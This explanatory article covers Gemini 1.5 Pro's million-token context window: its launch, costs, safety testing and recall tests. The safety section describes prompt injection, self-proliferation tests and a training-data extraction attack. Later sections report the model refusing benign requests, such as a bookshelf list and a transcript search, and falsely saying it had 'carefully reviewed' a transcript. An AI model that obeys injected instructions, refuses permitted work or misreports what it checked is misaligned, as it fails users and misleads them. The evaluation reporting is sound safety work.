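# Gemini 1.5 Pro and the million-token context window

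## What did Google release in February 2024?

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model built by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Gemini 1.5 Pro also accepted images, video and, from April, speech. Its main novelty was that a single prompt could hold up to 1 million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words, when the highest limit among other publicly available models was 200,000 tokens. Google offered the model to developers and companies until September 2025.

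### Tokens, context and learning from a prompt

Before a language model can process anything, software cuts the input into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or a small piece of an image, video or sound. Google equates a million tokens with 700,000 words, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. The user's instructions, any documents, and the earlier part of the conversation must all fit inside it for the model to use them in its answer. Google's explainer *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), published the day after the announcement, illustrated the limit with the example of a chatbot that "forgot" something after a few turns.

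Putting a book into the context window is different from training a model on it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce the difference between the prediction and the real token. These adjustments affect every later user. A book in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but the model can use its exact wording while it answers. The next request has to include the book again or point to a stored copy.

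A company that wants answers based on its own manual can put the manual in the prompt or fine-tune a model, which means giving it a further, smaller round of training on chosen examples. The prompt is easier to change and gives the model the manual's exact words, but the company pays to process them. Google promoted both methods on the same day.

In-context learning means that a model learns a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt might contain three sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth sentence for the model to translate. A long context window can hold a textbook instead of three examples. Google showcased this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, which the model translated using a grammar book in its prompt.

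### The model and the size of its window

A week earlier, Google had given subscribers access to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model. Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, announced 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. They described it as a mid-size model that performed broadly as well as Ultra while using less computing power. They attributed this partly to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. They also reported that 1.5 Pro beat its direct predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on 87% of the benchmarks Google used in developing its models.

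That percentage counts wins but doesn't measure their size, and Google both chose and ran the tests. Some outside evidence suggests the model was strong. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, and its page *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)* ranks the updated May 2024 version fourth of 57 models at its release. It has since dropped to 181st of 248.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard context window of 128,000 tokens. A limited group of developers and business customers could try 1 million tokens in a private preview, through AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers, and Vertex AI, its cloud platform for companies. The trial was free, and Google warned testers to expect longer waits. The team had originally aimed for 128,000 tokens, but Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, told Gartenberg that he had proposed 1 million as a more ambitious goal.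 Google also reported research runs at up to 10 million tokens but did not offer that size to customers.

Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens, so the preview's window was about 31 times as large. The 200,000-token maximum that Google (2024) cited on its developer blog matches the window of Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The planned standard window of 1.5 Pro was thus smaller than what a competitor already sold, and only the preview's window was larger.

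*The AI detective* (Wong, 2024) reports that Buster Keaton's silent comedy *Sherlock Jr.*, sampled at one frame per second, came to 2,674 frames and 684,000 tokens, or about 256 tokens a frame. An hour of video at that rate takes about 920,000 tokens, which is consistent with Google's statement that the window held one hour. The programmer Simon Willison got a similar rate with his own footage, reporting in *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video* that a seven-second clip used 1,841 tokens, or 263 a second. Sampling once a second keeps the token count down, but an event that starts and ends between two samples never reaches the model.

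Audio uses far fewer tokens per second than video. Google's launch figure of 11 hours of audio per million tokens implies about 25 tokens a second. *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, a later Google guide for developers, gives 32 tokens a second, at which rate a million tokens would hold a little under nine hours.

The table applies the launch rates to each window. Apart from the token counts, its entries are approximate conversions.

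| Model and window | Tokens | Words | Video | Audio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.0 | 32,000 | 22,000 | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, standard | 128,000 | 90,000 | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, preview | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 65 minutes | 11 hours |

### The demonstrations

Google published recordings of the model processing three long inputs. The first was a 402-page PDF of transcripts from Apollo 11, the 1969 mission that landed people on the Moon. It came to almost 330,000 tokens, about a third of the preview window. The presenters asked the model for three comic moments, with quotations from the transcript.

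The second demonstration used the silent film *Sherlock Jr.* AI Studio split uploaded video into frames and discarded the sound, which doesn't matter for a silent film. In the version shown to the press, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024), a user asked what was written on a piece of paper that someone in the film takes from a pocket. After about a minute, the model gave the time of the scene, identified the paper as a pawn ticket and cited the date on it. The user then supplied a simple line drawing of water pouring onto an actor and asked when that happened, and the model gave the time of that scene too. A text search could not have matched a drawing to a scene in a film.

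The third input was computer code. Google's *Problem solving across 100,633 lines of code* (2024) listed 816,511 tokens of code, 256 for an image, and written questions that brought the total to 818,495. The image used as many tokens as one frame of the film. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the model could explain how parts of such a codebase worked and suggest useful changes to it. The code averaged eight tokens a line, which is why 100,000 lines fitted into a window that Google advertised as holding "over 30,000" lines.

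Google chose these examples. It described the code recording as one continuous interaction, and it sped up the clips on its developer blog. The three successes show that the model could do such things at least once, but a viewer cannot tell how often it failed or how many other films or questions Google tried first.

Early testers had more mixed results. Mowshowitz (2024) collected their reports in *The One and a Half Gemini* in the weeks after the launch. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, planted two anachronisms in *The Great Gatsby*. The model found both, but also flagged the "Swastika Holding Company", which is in the original novel. For another tester, the model summarised a long video within a minute but left out important points and got the final outcome wrong. It first refused to list the books in Willison's bookshelf video, apparently because of the word "cocktail", then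 produced a usable list with one invented entry. These reports are anecdotal, and Mowshowitz noted that he saw one glowing review only because Hassabis had reposted it.

### What Google said about safety

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google had evaluated Gemini 1.5 Pro extensively before release, as it had Gemini 1.0, including for content safety (output such as hate speech or dangerous instructions) and representational harms (such as stereotyped output about particular groups of people). Google was still "developing further tests" for the model's new long-context abilities, so the first customers had the million-token window before Google had finished those tests. Mowshowitz found that the technical report published with the model gave no further detail on the methods of the safety tests and reported scores similar to those of Gemini 1.0 Pro.

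Google said considerably more when it updated the report in May 2024. By then, its researchers had published a set of tests for dangerous abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024). They had piloted the tests on Gemini models and found no strong dangerous capabilities, but flagged early warning signs. The updated report covered five areas for 1.5 Pro: self-proliferation (whether a model could spread and sustain itself without human help), offensive hacking, detecting flaws in code, persuasion, and knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

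Mowshowitz's *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024) notes that the model passed 56% of the intermediate milestones on self-proliferation, a substantial rise, but completed no task from start to finish. The hacking, code and weapons tests showed nothing worrying. In the persuasion tests, the model did well at charming people but scored below Gemini 1.0 Ultra on several tests that involved deception or money.

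The results looked worse for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or email so that a model processing it follows them instead of the user's. Mowshowitz judged from Google's figures that the Gemini models were highly vulnerable, and he credited Google with publishing the result and admitting that much work remained. The weakness matters for a model marketed on how many of other people's documents it can process, because each added document could contain hidden instructions.

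The May report also covered risks that come with longer context windows. One known attack tries to make a model repeat passages from its training data. It worked about 0.17% of the time and mostly produced generic, harmless text, but Google noted that it was more likely to succeed with longer windows. By then Google had also run a safety test with long inputs. Mowshowitz doubted that the test's content was representative of real use, so the test only partly filled the gap Google had acknowledged in February.

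Outside groups tested a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks, according to a passage of Google's report reproduced in the discussion of *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. Google paid the testers, who came from universities, civil society and business. They designed their own methods, and some worked full-time while others worked one to three days a week. They could use the model through a chat page or their own programs and could turn off its safety filters, the separate checks that block unwanted material. Google reported that the tests found only marginal gains in hacking ability and nothing important on weapons.

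The post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* criticised Google for sharing only a version that had already gone through safety fine-tuning, and for not letting the testers fine-tune it themselves. A model trained to refuse a question may still be able to answer it, so such tests can understate what a determined attacker could extract. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a later study from the research organisation FAR.AI, had the same problem with 1.5 Pro and three rival models. Its researchers had no access to versions without safety measures, so they had to estimate the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry from questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.

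### From preview to retirement

The private preview lasted less than two months. On 9 April 2024, Google opened the model to developers in more than 180 countries and added the ability to process speech (Konzelmann and Li, 2024). Until then, most developers could not use the capacity for 11 hours of audio that Google had announced in February.

General availability, the point at which Google supports a model for use in commercial products, followed in late May. Google's developer release notes give the date as 23 May, while Google Cloud, which runs Vertex AI, lists 24 May. Paid use through AI Studio began on 30 May, according to *Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash GA, 1.5 Flash tuning support* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024).

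Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, announced a version with a 2-million-token window on 14 May, available through a waiting list, and said the model now came with a 1-million-token window. Google opened the larger window to all developers on 27 June. Wong equated it with about 1.5 million words or 5,000 pages. Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*, acknowledged that a larger window could raise costs and pointed developers to context caching, which lowers the price of reusing the same long material across several prompts.

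Google kept the old standard of 128,000 tokens as a pricing threshold. When it released an improved version, 1.5 Pro-002, on 24 September 2024, it cut the price of input by 64% and of output by 52%, but only for prompts shorter than 128,000 tokens. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) also announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that the new version would run without safety filters unless developers switched them on.

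Google Cloud retired the first stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 May 2025 and version 002 on 24 September 2025. Five days later, Google shut the model down in its other developer service, the Gemini API. By October 2026, Google was offering Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model there. Google never released the weights of 1.5 Pro, so outside researchers can no longer rerun the tests behind its published scores.

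## How can a model take in a million tokens, and what limits the length?

A model can take in a million tokens if its operator has enough computing power to compare the tokens with one another and enough chip memory to hold the intermediate results. Google has not explained how it met these needs for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did publicise the model's mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the computation needed to process each token but does little to reduce the computation and memory demands that grow with the length of the prompt.

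Gemini 1.5 Pro is a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A Transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, in which each token draws information from the other tokens in the context. The second is a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's vector separately.

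### The mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, where an ordinary layer has one. It also has a router, a small set of learned weights that chooses among them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe the steps for a token with vector x:

1. The router multiplies x by its weights, which gives each expert a score.
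2. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger weights.
3. The k experts with the largest weights process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each active expert's output by its weight and adds the results: y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x).

In the formula, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not choose. Suppose k is 2 and the two chosen experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.0. If the layer uses a softmax to make their weights add up to 1, as many designs do, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

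For example, a hypothetical model might have eight experts of 10 billion parameters (individual weights) each, counted across all layers, and another 5 billion parameters that every token uses, mostly for attention. With two experts active, a token uses only 25 billion of the model's 85 billion parameters, or 29%. The operator still has to keep all 85 billion in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

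In the published designs, the router assigns each token to experts separately at each MoE layer, so a long prompt is likely to use all of the experts. Google's developer blog described the model as one that "routes your request" to a group of experts, which could suggest instead that a question about law goes to a legal expert.

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more. Designers counter this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. Fedus and colleagues multiply the share of tokens each expert receives by the average weight the router gives it, add up the products and multiply the sum by the number of experts. With eight experts, the result is 1 if the work is spread evenly and 8 if one expert gets everything. They also cap the number of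 tokens an expert can take at once. Tokens over the cap skip the experts in that layer, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

Pichai and Hassabis traced the design of 1.5 Pro to Google research that began before Transformers. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed MoE layers between the layers of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. They built models with up to 137 billion parameters. In one comparison, they held the computation per word roughly constant and raised the number of experts to 4,096, with four active at a time. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, fell by 24%.

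In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to the Transformer by replacing every other feed-forward network with an MoE layer that sent each token to at most two experts. They trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters, 16 times as many as their 37.5-billion-parameter model, using only 3.6 times the compute. Fedus and colleagues then simplified the router to choose a single expert and scaled the design to a trillion parameters. On identical hardware, one of their smaller models reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, while T5-Large, a conventional model, took 131.

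### Why length is expensive

None of that work removed the main computational burden of a long prompt, which is attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token it can draw on, giving one score per pair. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer adds up the values using these weights. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key.

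The number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 1 million tokens has about 977 times as many pairs as one of 32,000, although it is about 31 times as long. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, which roughly halves both counts and leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

Memory is the other cost. When the model writes its answer, each new token needs the keys and values of everything before it. Recomputing them each time would be very slow, so the system stores them in a key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

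2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of their vectors. If the invented model has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 262,144 bytes, and a million tokens take up about 262 GB.

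The table extends this example, assuming 32 query heads and one key-value head for every four of them, a common way to shrink the cache. Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, which comes to 50 billion operations per token at any context length. The "MoE saving" column compares the total with that of a model that runs all 85 billion parameters for every token.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Attention operations per token, on average | MoE saving | Key-value cache |
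|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 17 billion | 64% | 8 GB |
| 128,000 | 67 billion | 51% | 34 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 524 billion | 17% | 262 GB |
| 10,000,000 | 5,243 billion | 2% | 2,621 GB |

At 32,000 tokens, the experts reduce the computation by almost two-thirds. At a million, attention accounts for about 90% of the remaining computation, and the experts barely affect it. They don't shrink the cache either.

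A model does not need a mixture of experts to have a window of 1 million tokens. Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also had a window of that size. Gradient Flow's *Gemini 1.5 Technical Report*, a commentary on Google's paper, describes Flash as a dense model, meaning one without separate experts, which Google trained to imitate Pro. The mixture of experts probably made Pro cheaper to run.

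*Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) lists Google's TPU v4, a chip for AI work, at 275 trillion operations a second and 32 GB of memory. The invented model's weights and million-token cache total 432 GB, so holding them would require 14 of these chips. Processing the prompt would take at least 35 minutes of one chip's computing time, or about half a minute if 64 chips split the work perfectly. Ten million tokens would take more than two days of one chip's time.

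### What Google disclosed

Google disclosed little about the design of 1.5 Pro beyond its use of a mixture of experts. It did not say how many parameters the model had, how many experts it had or how many of them were active for each token. Pichai and Hassabis attributed the longer window only to "a series of machine learning innovations".

The team told Gartenberg that early explorations by a colleague, Pranav Shyam, pointed the research in a useful direction. Denis Teplyashin, an engineer on the project, described several advances that built on one another and took the model from the planned 128,000 tokens to 512,000, then 1 million, then 10 million in internal tests. He did not say what the advances were.

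Savinov, the research lead who had proposed 1 million tokens, said that 10 million was "already close to the thermal limit" of Google's chips, and that the model might handle more on better hardware. A chip can safely give off only so much heat, which limits how much computing it can do. His remark suggests that the tests stopped at 10 million tokens because of limited computing power. This is consistent with the growth in computation, since going from 1 million to 10 million tokens multiplies the number of token pairs by 100. The hardware limit does not show how well the model used a prompt that long.

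Google was no more specific a year and a half later. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on a later generation, confirmed that those models also used a mixture of experts and credited their better handling of long prompts to "modeling and data advances".

### Published ways to reach such lengths

Other researchers have published methods that could produce a window of this size. Google has not said whether 1.5 Pro used any of them.

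Ring Attention, which Liu and colleagues published four months before the release of 1.5 Pro, spreads a long prompt over many chips. Earlier methods computed attention in blocks to avoid storing the full table of scores, but each layer's output still had to fit in memory. For 100 million tokens, that would take over 1,000 GB even for a modest model.

In Ring Attention, each chip holds one block of the prompt and computes its queries, keys and values. The chips form a ring. Each chip computes attention between its own queries and the keys and values it currently holds, while passing those keys and values to the next chip and receiving another block of them from the previous one. After a full circuit, every query has been compared with every key. The blocks can arrive in any order because the result is a weighted average, which a chip can compute by keeping running totals of the weights and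 the weighted values.

The transfers add no delay as long as computing on a block takes longer than sending it. On a TPU v4, blocks of about 1,000 tokens are long enough, while Nvidia A100 chips with a slower network between them need blocks of about 24,500 tokens. On the largest TPU v4 cluster in the study, a model with 7 billion parameters could train on sequences of about 8 million tokens, 512 times as long as the best earlier method allowed.

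Ring Attention computes exactly the same result as ordinary attention, so it still has to process the same number of pairs of tokens. The memory limit, however, now depends on how many chips the operator has. Google has enough chips that it could plausibly have reached a million tokens this way, but heat and computing time would still have become a problem at 10 million.

Sparse attention reduces the computation itself by letting each token use only some of the earlier ones. If each token in a million-token prompt used 2,000 others, the model would compute about 2 billion pairs instead of 500 billion. However, the model might skip a token that turns out to matter. Choosing which tokens to use also takes computation, and if a method scores every pair to choose them, that computation still grows with the square of the length.

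On 2 December 2026, the start-up Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a model built around a form of sparse attention, with a window of 4 million tokens. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the company reports that the computation needed to choose tokens and attend to them grows in proportion to length. To process a prompt of 128,000 tokens, an attention layer needs 23 times fewer operations than a standard one, and at 4 million tokens it needs 575 times fewer.

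The company's timings are consistent with that account. Savant starts its answer after 10 seconds with a million-token prompt and after 45 seconds with 4 million, so a prompt four times as long makes the wait 4.5 times as long. With ordinary attention on the same hardware, the wait would be up to 16 times as long. Subquadratic also trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens so that it would learn to use information from that far back.

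### Window lengths since 2024

Google's context windows have not grown since 2024, when a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million tokens. The main Gemini models that followed went back to about 1 million. The output limit has grown, from about 8,000 tokens per answer in Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 64,000 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the same output limit for Gemini 3 Pro.

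Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to developers on 13 October 2026, raised the output limit to 1,048,576 tokens. The prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer all share one window of that size, according to *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. A prompt of 900,000 tokens leaves about 149,000 for the reasoning and answer. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the same shared limit for the later models Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Hydrogen and Neon write at most 65,536 tokens at a time, after which a developer has to ask them to continue.

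Google also trained the Gemini 2.5 models to work with 66 tokens per video frame instead of 258, so a million-token window can hold about three hours of video instead of about one.

Competitors now offer context windows as long as the one that set 1.5 Pro apart. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can use up to 922,000. Meta's Muse models and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accept 1 million, according to Google Cloud, which resells them. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reports the same length for Alibaba's newest model.

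| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest output (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 64,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 64,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.05 million, shared | 1.05 million, less the prompt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million, shared | 128,000 |

Price can discourage customers from filling these windows. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles the rate for the whole prompt if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.72, while one of 922,000 costs $18.44. Reusing a stored prompt costs a tenth as much because the service doesn't have to process it again.

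Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*, reports that companies Subquadratic has worked with typically use between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million, according to its chief executive, Alex Whedon. The firm had offered a 12-million-token model in May, but Whedon said he started Savant at 4 million to give customers time to adjust. He sells long windows, so his view that customers would benefit from longer prompts needs independent support. His account of their current use is more credible because it doesn't help his case.

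Users may also get a smaller window than the one advertised. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, June 2026) reported complaints about the Gemini chat app, which Google advertised to paying subscribers as having a window of up to 1 million tokens. One user wrote that the app could take in a huge file with the first message but then kept track of only about 16,000 tokens of conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. Others found that AI Studio provided the full window.

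The 16,000 figure is one user's estimate, and Google had not responded when Simons published the article. The complaints are plausible, though, because an app can drop or shorten earlier messages before it passes a conversation to the model. This would save the operator computing time and memory, and the user would notice only that the chatbot had forgotten parts of the conversation.

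## How reliably does it find and use what is in a long prompt?

A model may overlook parts of a long prompt even when it receives the whole thing. Gemini 1.5 Pro almost always found a single planted fact among a million tokens. When Google asked it for 100 facts at once, it returned about 60. When an outside group gave it a television transcript, the model returned a much smaller share of what the group asked for. By September 2026, the best score on one of the harder tests was close to perfect, but that test covers only one kind of task.

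### One needle

The needle-in-a-haystack test is the simplest check of whether a model can find something in a long prompt. Wong describes the procedure:

1. The tester inserts a random fact (the needle) into a long text (the haystack).
2. The tester asks the model for that fact.
3. The tester repeats this with haystacks of different lengths and with the needle at different depths, from the beginning of the text to the end.
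4. The tester scores each answer and calculates the average.

A tester might insert "Marta keeps the spare key in the piano" halfway through a history of Rome, then ask where Marta keeps the spare key. The sentence's position matters because a model might use the beginning and end of a prompt well but miss facts in the middle. Recall is the share of these inserted sentences, called needles, that the model returns correctly.

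At the launch, Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in inputs of up to 1 million tokens. Wong later gave the figure as more than 99.7% for text, video and audio alike. Google also tested much longer inputs:

| Haystack | Longest test | Tokens | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Text | about 7 million words | 10 million | 99.2% recall |
| Video | 10.5 hours | 9.9 million | found a secret word shown in the footage |
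| Audio | 107 hours | 9.7 million | 100% recall of a secret keyword |

The longest video and audio tests came after the launch. In a February 2024 post reproduced in *The One and a Half Gemini*, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind gave the limits as 2.8 million tokens for video (about three hours) and 2 million for audio (about 22 hours).

These results are strong, but the task is easy because the needle is unrelated to the text around it and usually shares words with the question. The Decoder's *Don't get too excited about Google Gemini Pro 1.5's giant context window* points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo also had perfect recall in Google's test, up to its limit of 128,000 tokens. The test therefore showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro could search a longer input than GPT-4 Turbo, but not which model searched better at lengths both could handle.

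### A hundred needles

Google made the task harder by hiding 100 needles in one input and asking the model to return all of them in a single answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall was about 60% at 1 million tokens, according to Wong. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 50% at 128,000 tokens. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said Gemini was ahead even on short inputs and stayed fairly steady up to a million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo declined faster. The Decoder put Gemini's average between 60% and 70%, with many individual results below 60%.

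Wong's post contains an error that makes Gemini look far better on this test. When comparing the two models, it gives Gemini's recall on the 100-needle task as more than 99.7% up to 1 million tokens and 99.2% at 10 million, but those are the single-needle figures. The previous paragraph of the post gives the correct figure of 60%.

The difference matters most when a task depends on several facts. Suppose a lawyer needs every clause in a contract that affects a payment. If the model finds each clause independently with probability p, the chance that it finds all n clauses is pⁿ. For five clauses, that chance is 98.5% with a recall of 0.997 and about 8% with a recall of 0.6.

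| Facts needed | Chance of finding all, 99.7% recall | Chance of finding all, 70% recall | Chance of finding all, 60% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.7% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 49% | 36% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3% | 0.6% |

Google's averages are not enough to confirm the assumption that the model finds each clause independently. With 60% recall, the chance of finding all five would be about 60% if the model tended to find either all or none, but close to zero if it nearly always missed at least one.

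A request for five facts may also be easier than a request for 100. But Roberts's *Needle Threading* tested 17 models and found that asking the stronger ones for more needles at once made relatively little difference, while longer inputs reduced their recall. A user could also ask for each fact separately, which would bring the task closer to the single-needle test, but this requires knowing what to ask for, and someone who wants every risk in a contract usually doesn't know that in advance.

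### Similar passages

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. The prompt is a long conversation in which the user makes many requests, some of them nearly identical, and finally asks the model to reproduce one earlier answer. For example, the conversation might contain three poems about rain among essays and poems on other subjects, and the user might ask for the second poem about rain. A search for "rain" would turn up all three, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

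Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 75% on this test at 1 million tokens. Wong took the result as a sign that the model could reason over long conversations. That is a generous interpretation, because the model only has to identify an old answer and copy it. The test is still closer to ordinary use than a single-needle test, since real documents often contain similar passages, such as successive drafts of a contract.

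### Questions about a novel

The Decoder objected that finding planted sentences is weak evidence that a model can summarise or analyse a document. Its reviewer had found that language models skipped relevant details even in 500-word texts, and considered this a worse fault than making things up. The reviewer asked whether anyone would hire an analyst likely to ignore 30% of a document.

The article attributes the missed needles to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models neglect the middle of a prompt. But it also reports that Gemini's accuracy was fairly even across the context window. If so, the model missed needles throughout the text, and moving important material to the beginning or end would not have helped much.

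Google did run one test that was closer to analysis. It gave the model Victor Hugo's novel *Les Misérables*, about 710,000 tokens long, and asked 100 questions about it. Human raters judged that 80% of the answers could be traced to the book, while an automatic rater put the figure at 91%. The human figure is safer to use because the automatic rater accepted some answers that people rejected, but with only 100 questions, it is still uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

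The Decoder noted that the test did not measure whether the answers were complete or captured the novel's nuances. A summary that mentions only Jean Valjean's theft of a loaf of bread would pass because the book supports it, even though it leaves out the most important part.

The Decoder also criticized Gemini 1.5 Pro for doing worse without the book than Gemini 1.0 did with passages from a search system. This criticism is weaker because the comparison doesn't test how well the model uses a long prompt. Without the book, the model has to answer from what it learned in training.

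### A television transcript

Some of the worst results came from the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world. *Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1 Million Token Model* describes its test on an extract from the Russian television channel Russia 1, which software had transcribed and translated into English. The extract mentioned Biden 26 times. GDELT asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to find every mention and quote the passage, a task close to a word processor's text search.

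The model found five of the 26 mentions (19%) on its first attempt. Two weeks later, the same prompt and file produced only an error message that the content was not permitted, although GDELT had set the adjustable safety filters to their lowest level. Putting the question before the transcript removed the error, but the model then found only one mention.

Google's product team and other experts suggested improvements to the prompt. GDELT told the model what the file was, instructed it to read carefully, marked where the transcript began and ended, and broke the text into paragraphs. GDELT ran this prompt on the same file ten times. The model found no mentions in three runs, one in three runs and two in four runs, an average of about 4% of the mentions. In one answer, the model wrote that it had "carefully reviewed the transcript again" and could confirm that there was only one mention. When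 GDELT added a worked example to the prompt, the model found two.

GDELT attributed the decline over the two weeks to changes in both the safety filters and the model. It argued that its results were so much worse than those circulating on social media because the popular tests used texts the model had probably seen in training, such as famous novels, where an inserted phrase stands out. Mollick's test with *The Great Gatsby* fits that description.

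The argument is plausible, but GDELT did not test it directly by making the same request about a well-known text. Its transcript was unfamiliar, but it was also machine-translated and on a politically sensitive subject, and the request called for a complete list. Any of these could have lowered the score. GDELT also did not try shorter extracts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. GDELT Project's *Google I/O 2024 Musings* reports more generally that performance tended to drop substantially as prompts approached the maximum length.

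Whatever caused the change within two weeks, a recall figure describes the service at the time of the test, because Google could alter the model and its filters without the customer changing anything. A company that had tested the model on its own documents would have needed to repeat the test regularly.

### The effect of length alone

Longer tests are often harder for reasons other than length. For instance, a longer conversation may contain more similar poems. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and the needle the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models that came out after the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro or competed with its successors, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

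The researchers used two haystacks, one of essays by the investor Paul Graham and one of scientific papers. For each, they wrote one question and eight needles that answered it, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. They tested every combination at eight input lengths, with the needle at 11 positions.

Accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The stronger models could answer even the loosely related questions when the input was short, so the questions were not too difficult. The needle's position made no notable difference, which is further evidence that not all such failures come from overlooking the middle of the input.

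Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave a college professor's advice, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models often responded that they could not find an answer. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice.

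All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order than when they left the essays intact. This was unexpected, because an out-of-place sentence would seem easier to spot in a coherent essay. Chroma did not explain the effect.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and a chatbot. The prompts averaged about 113,000 tokens with the full history and about 300 with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the short prompts. Letting models reason before answering improved their scores on both the long and short prompts, but a gap remained.

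Chroma has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a database that searches a company's documents for relevant passages, so that the prompt can stay short. It published its code, which lets others check the results, and its basic finding agrees with Roberts, who also found that many models could not use all the context they accepted. But the experiment with past conversations favours retrieval, because the short prompts contained passages that people had already identified as relevant, whereas a real search system would sometimes miss them.

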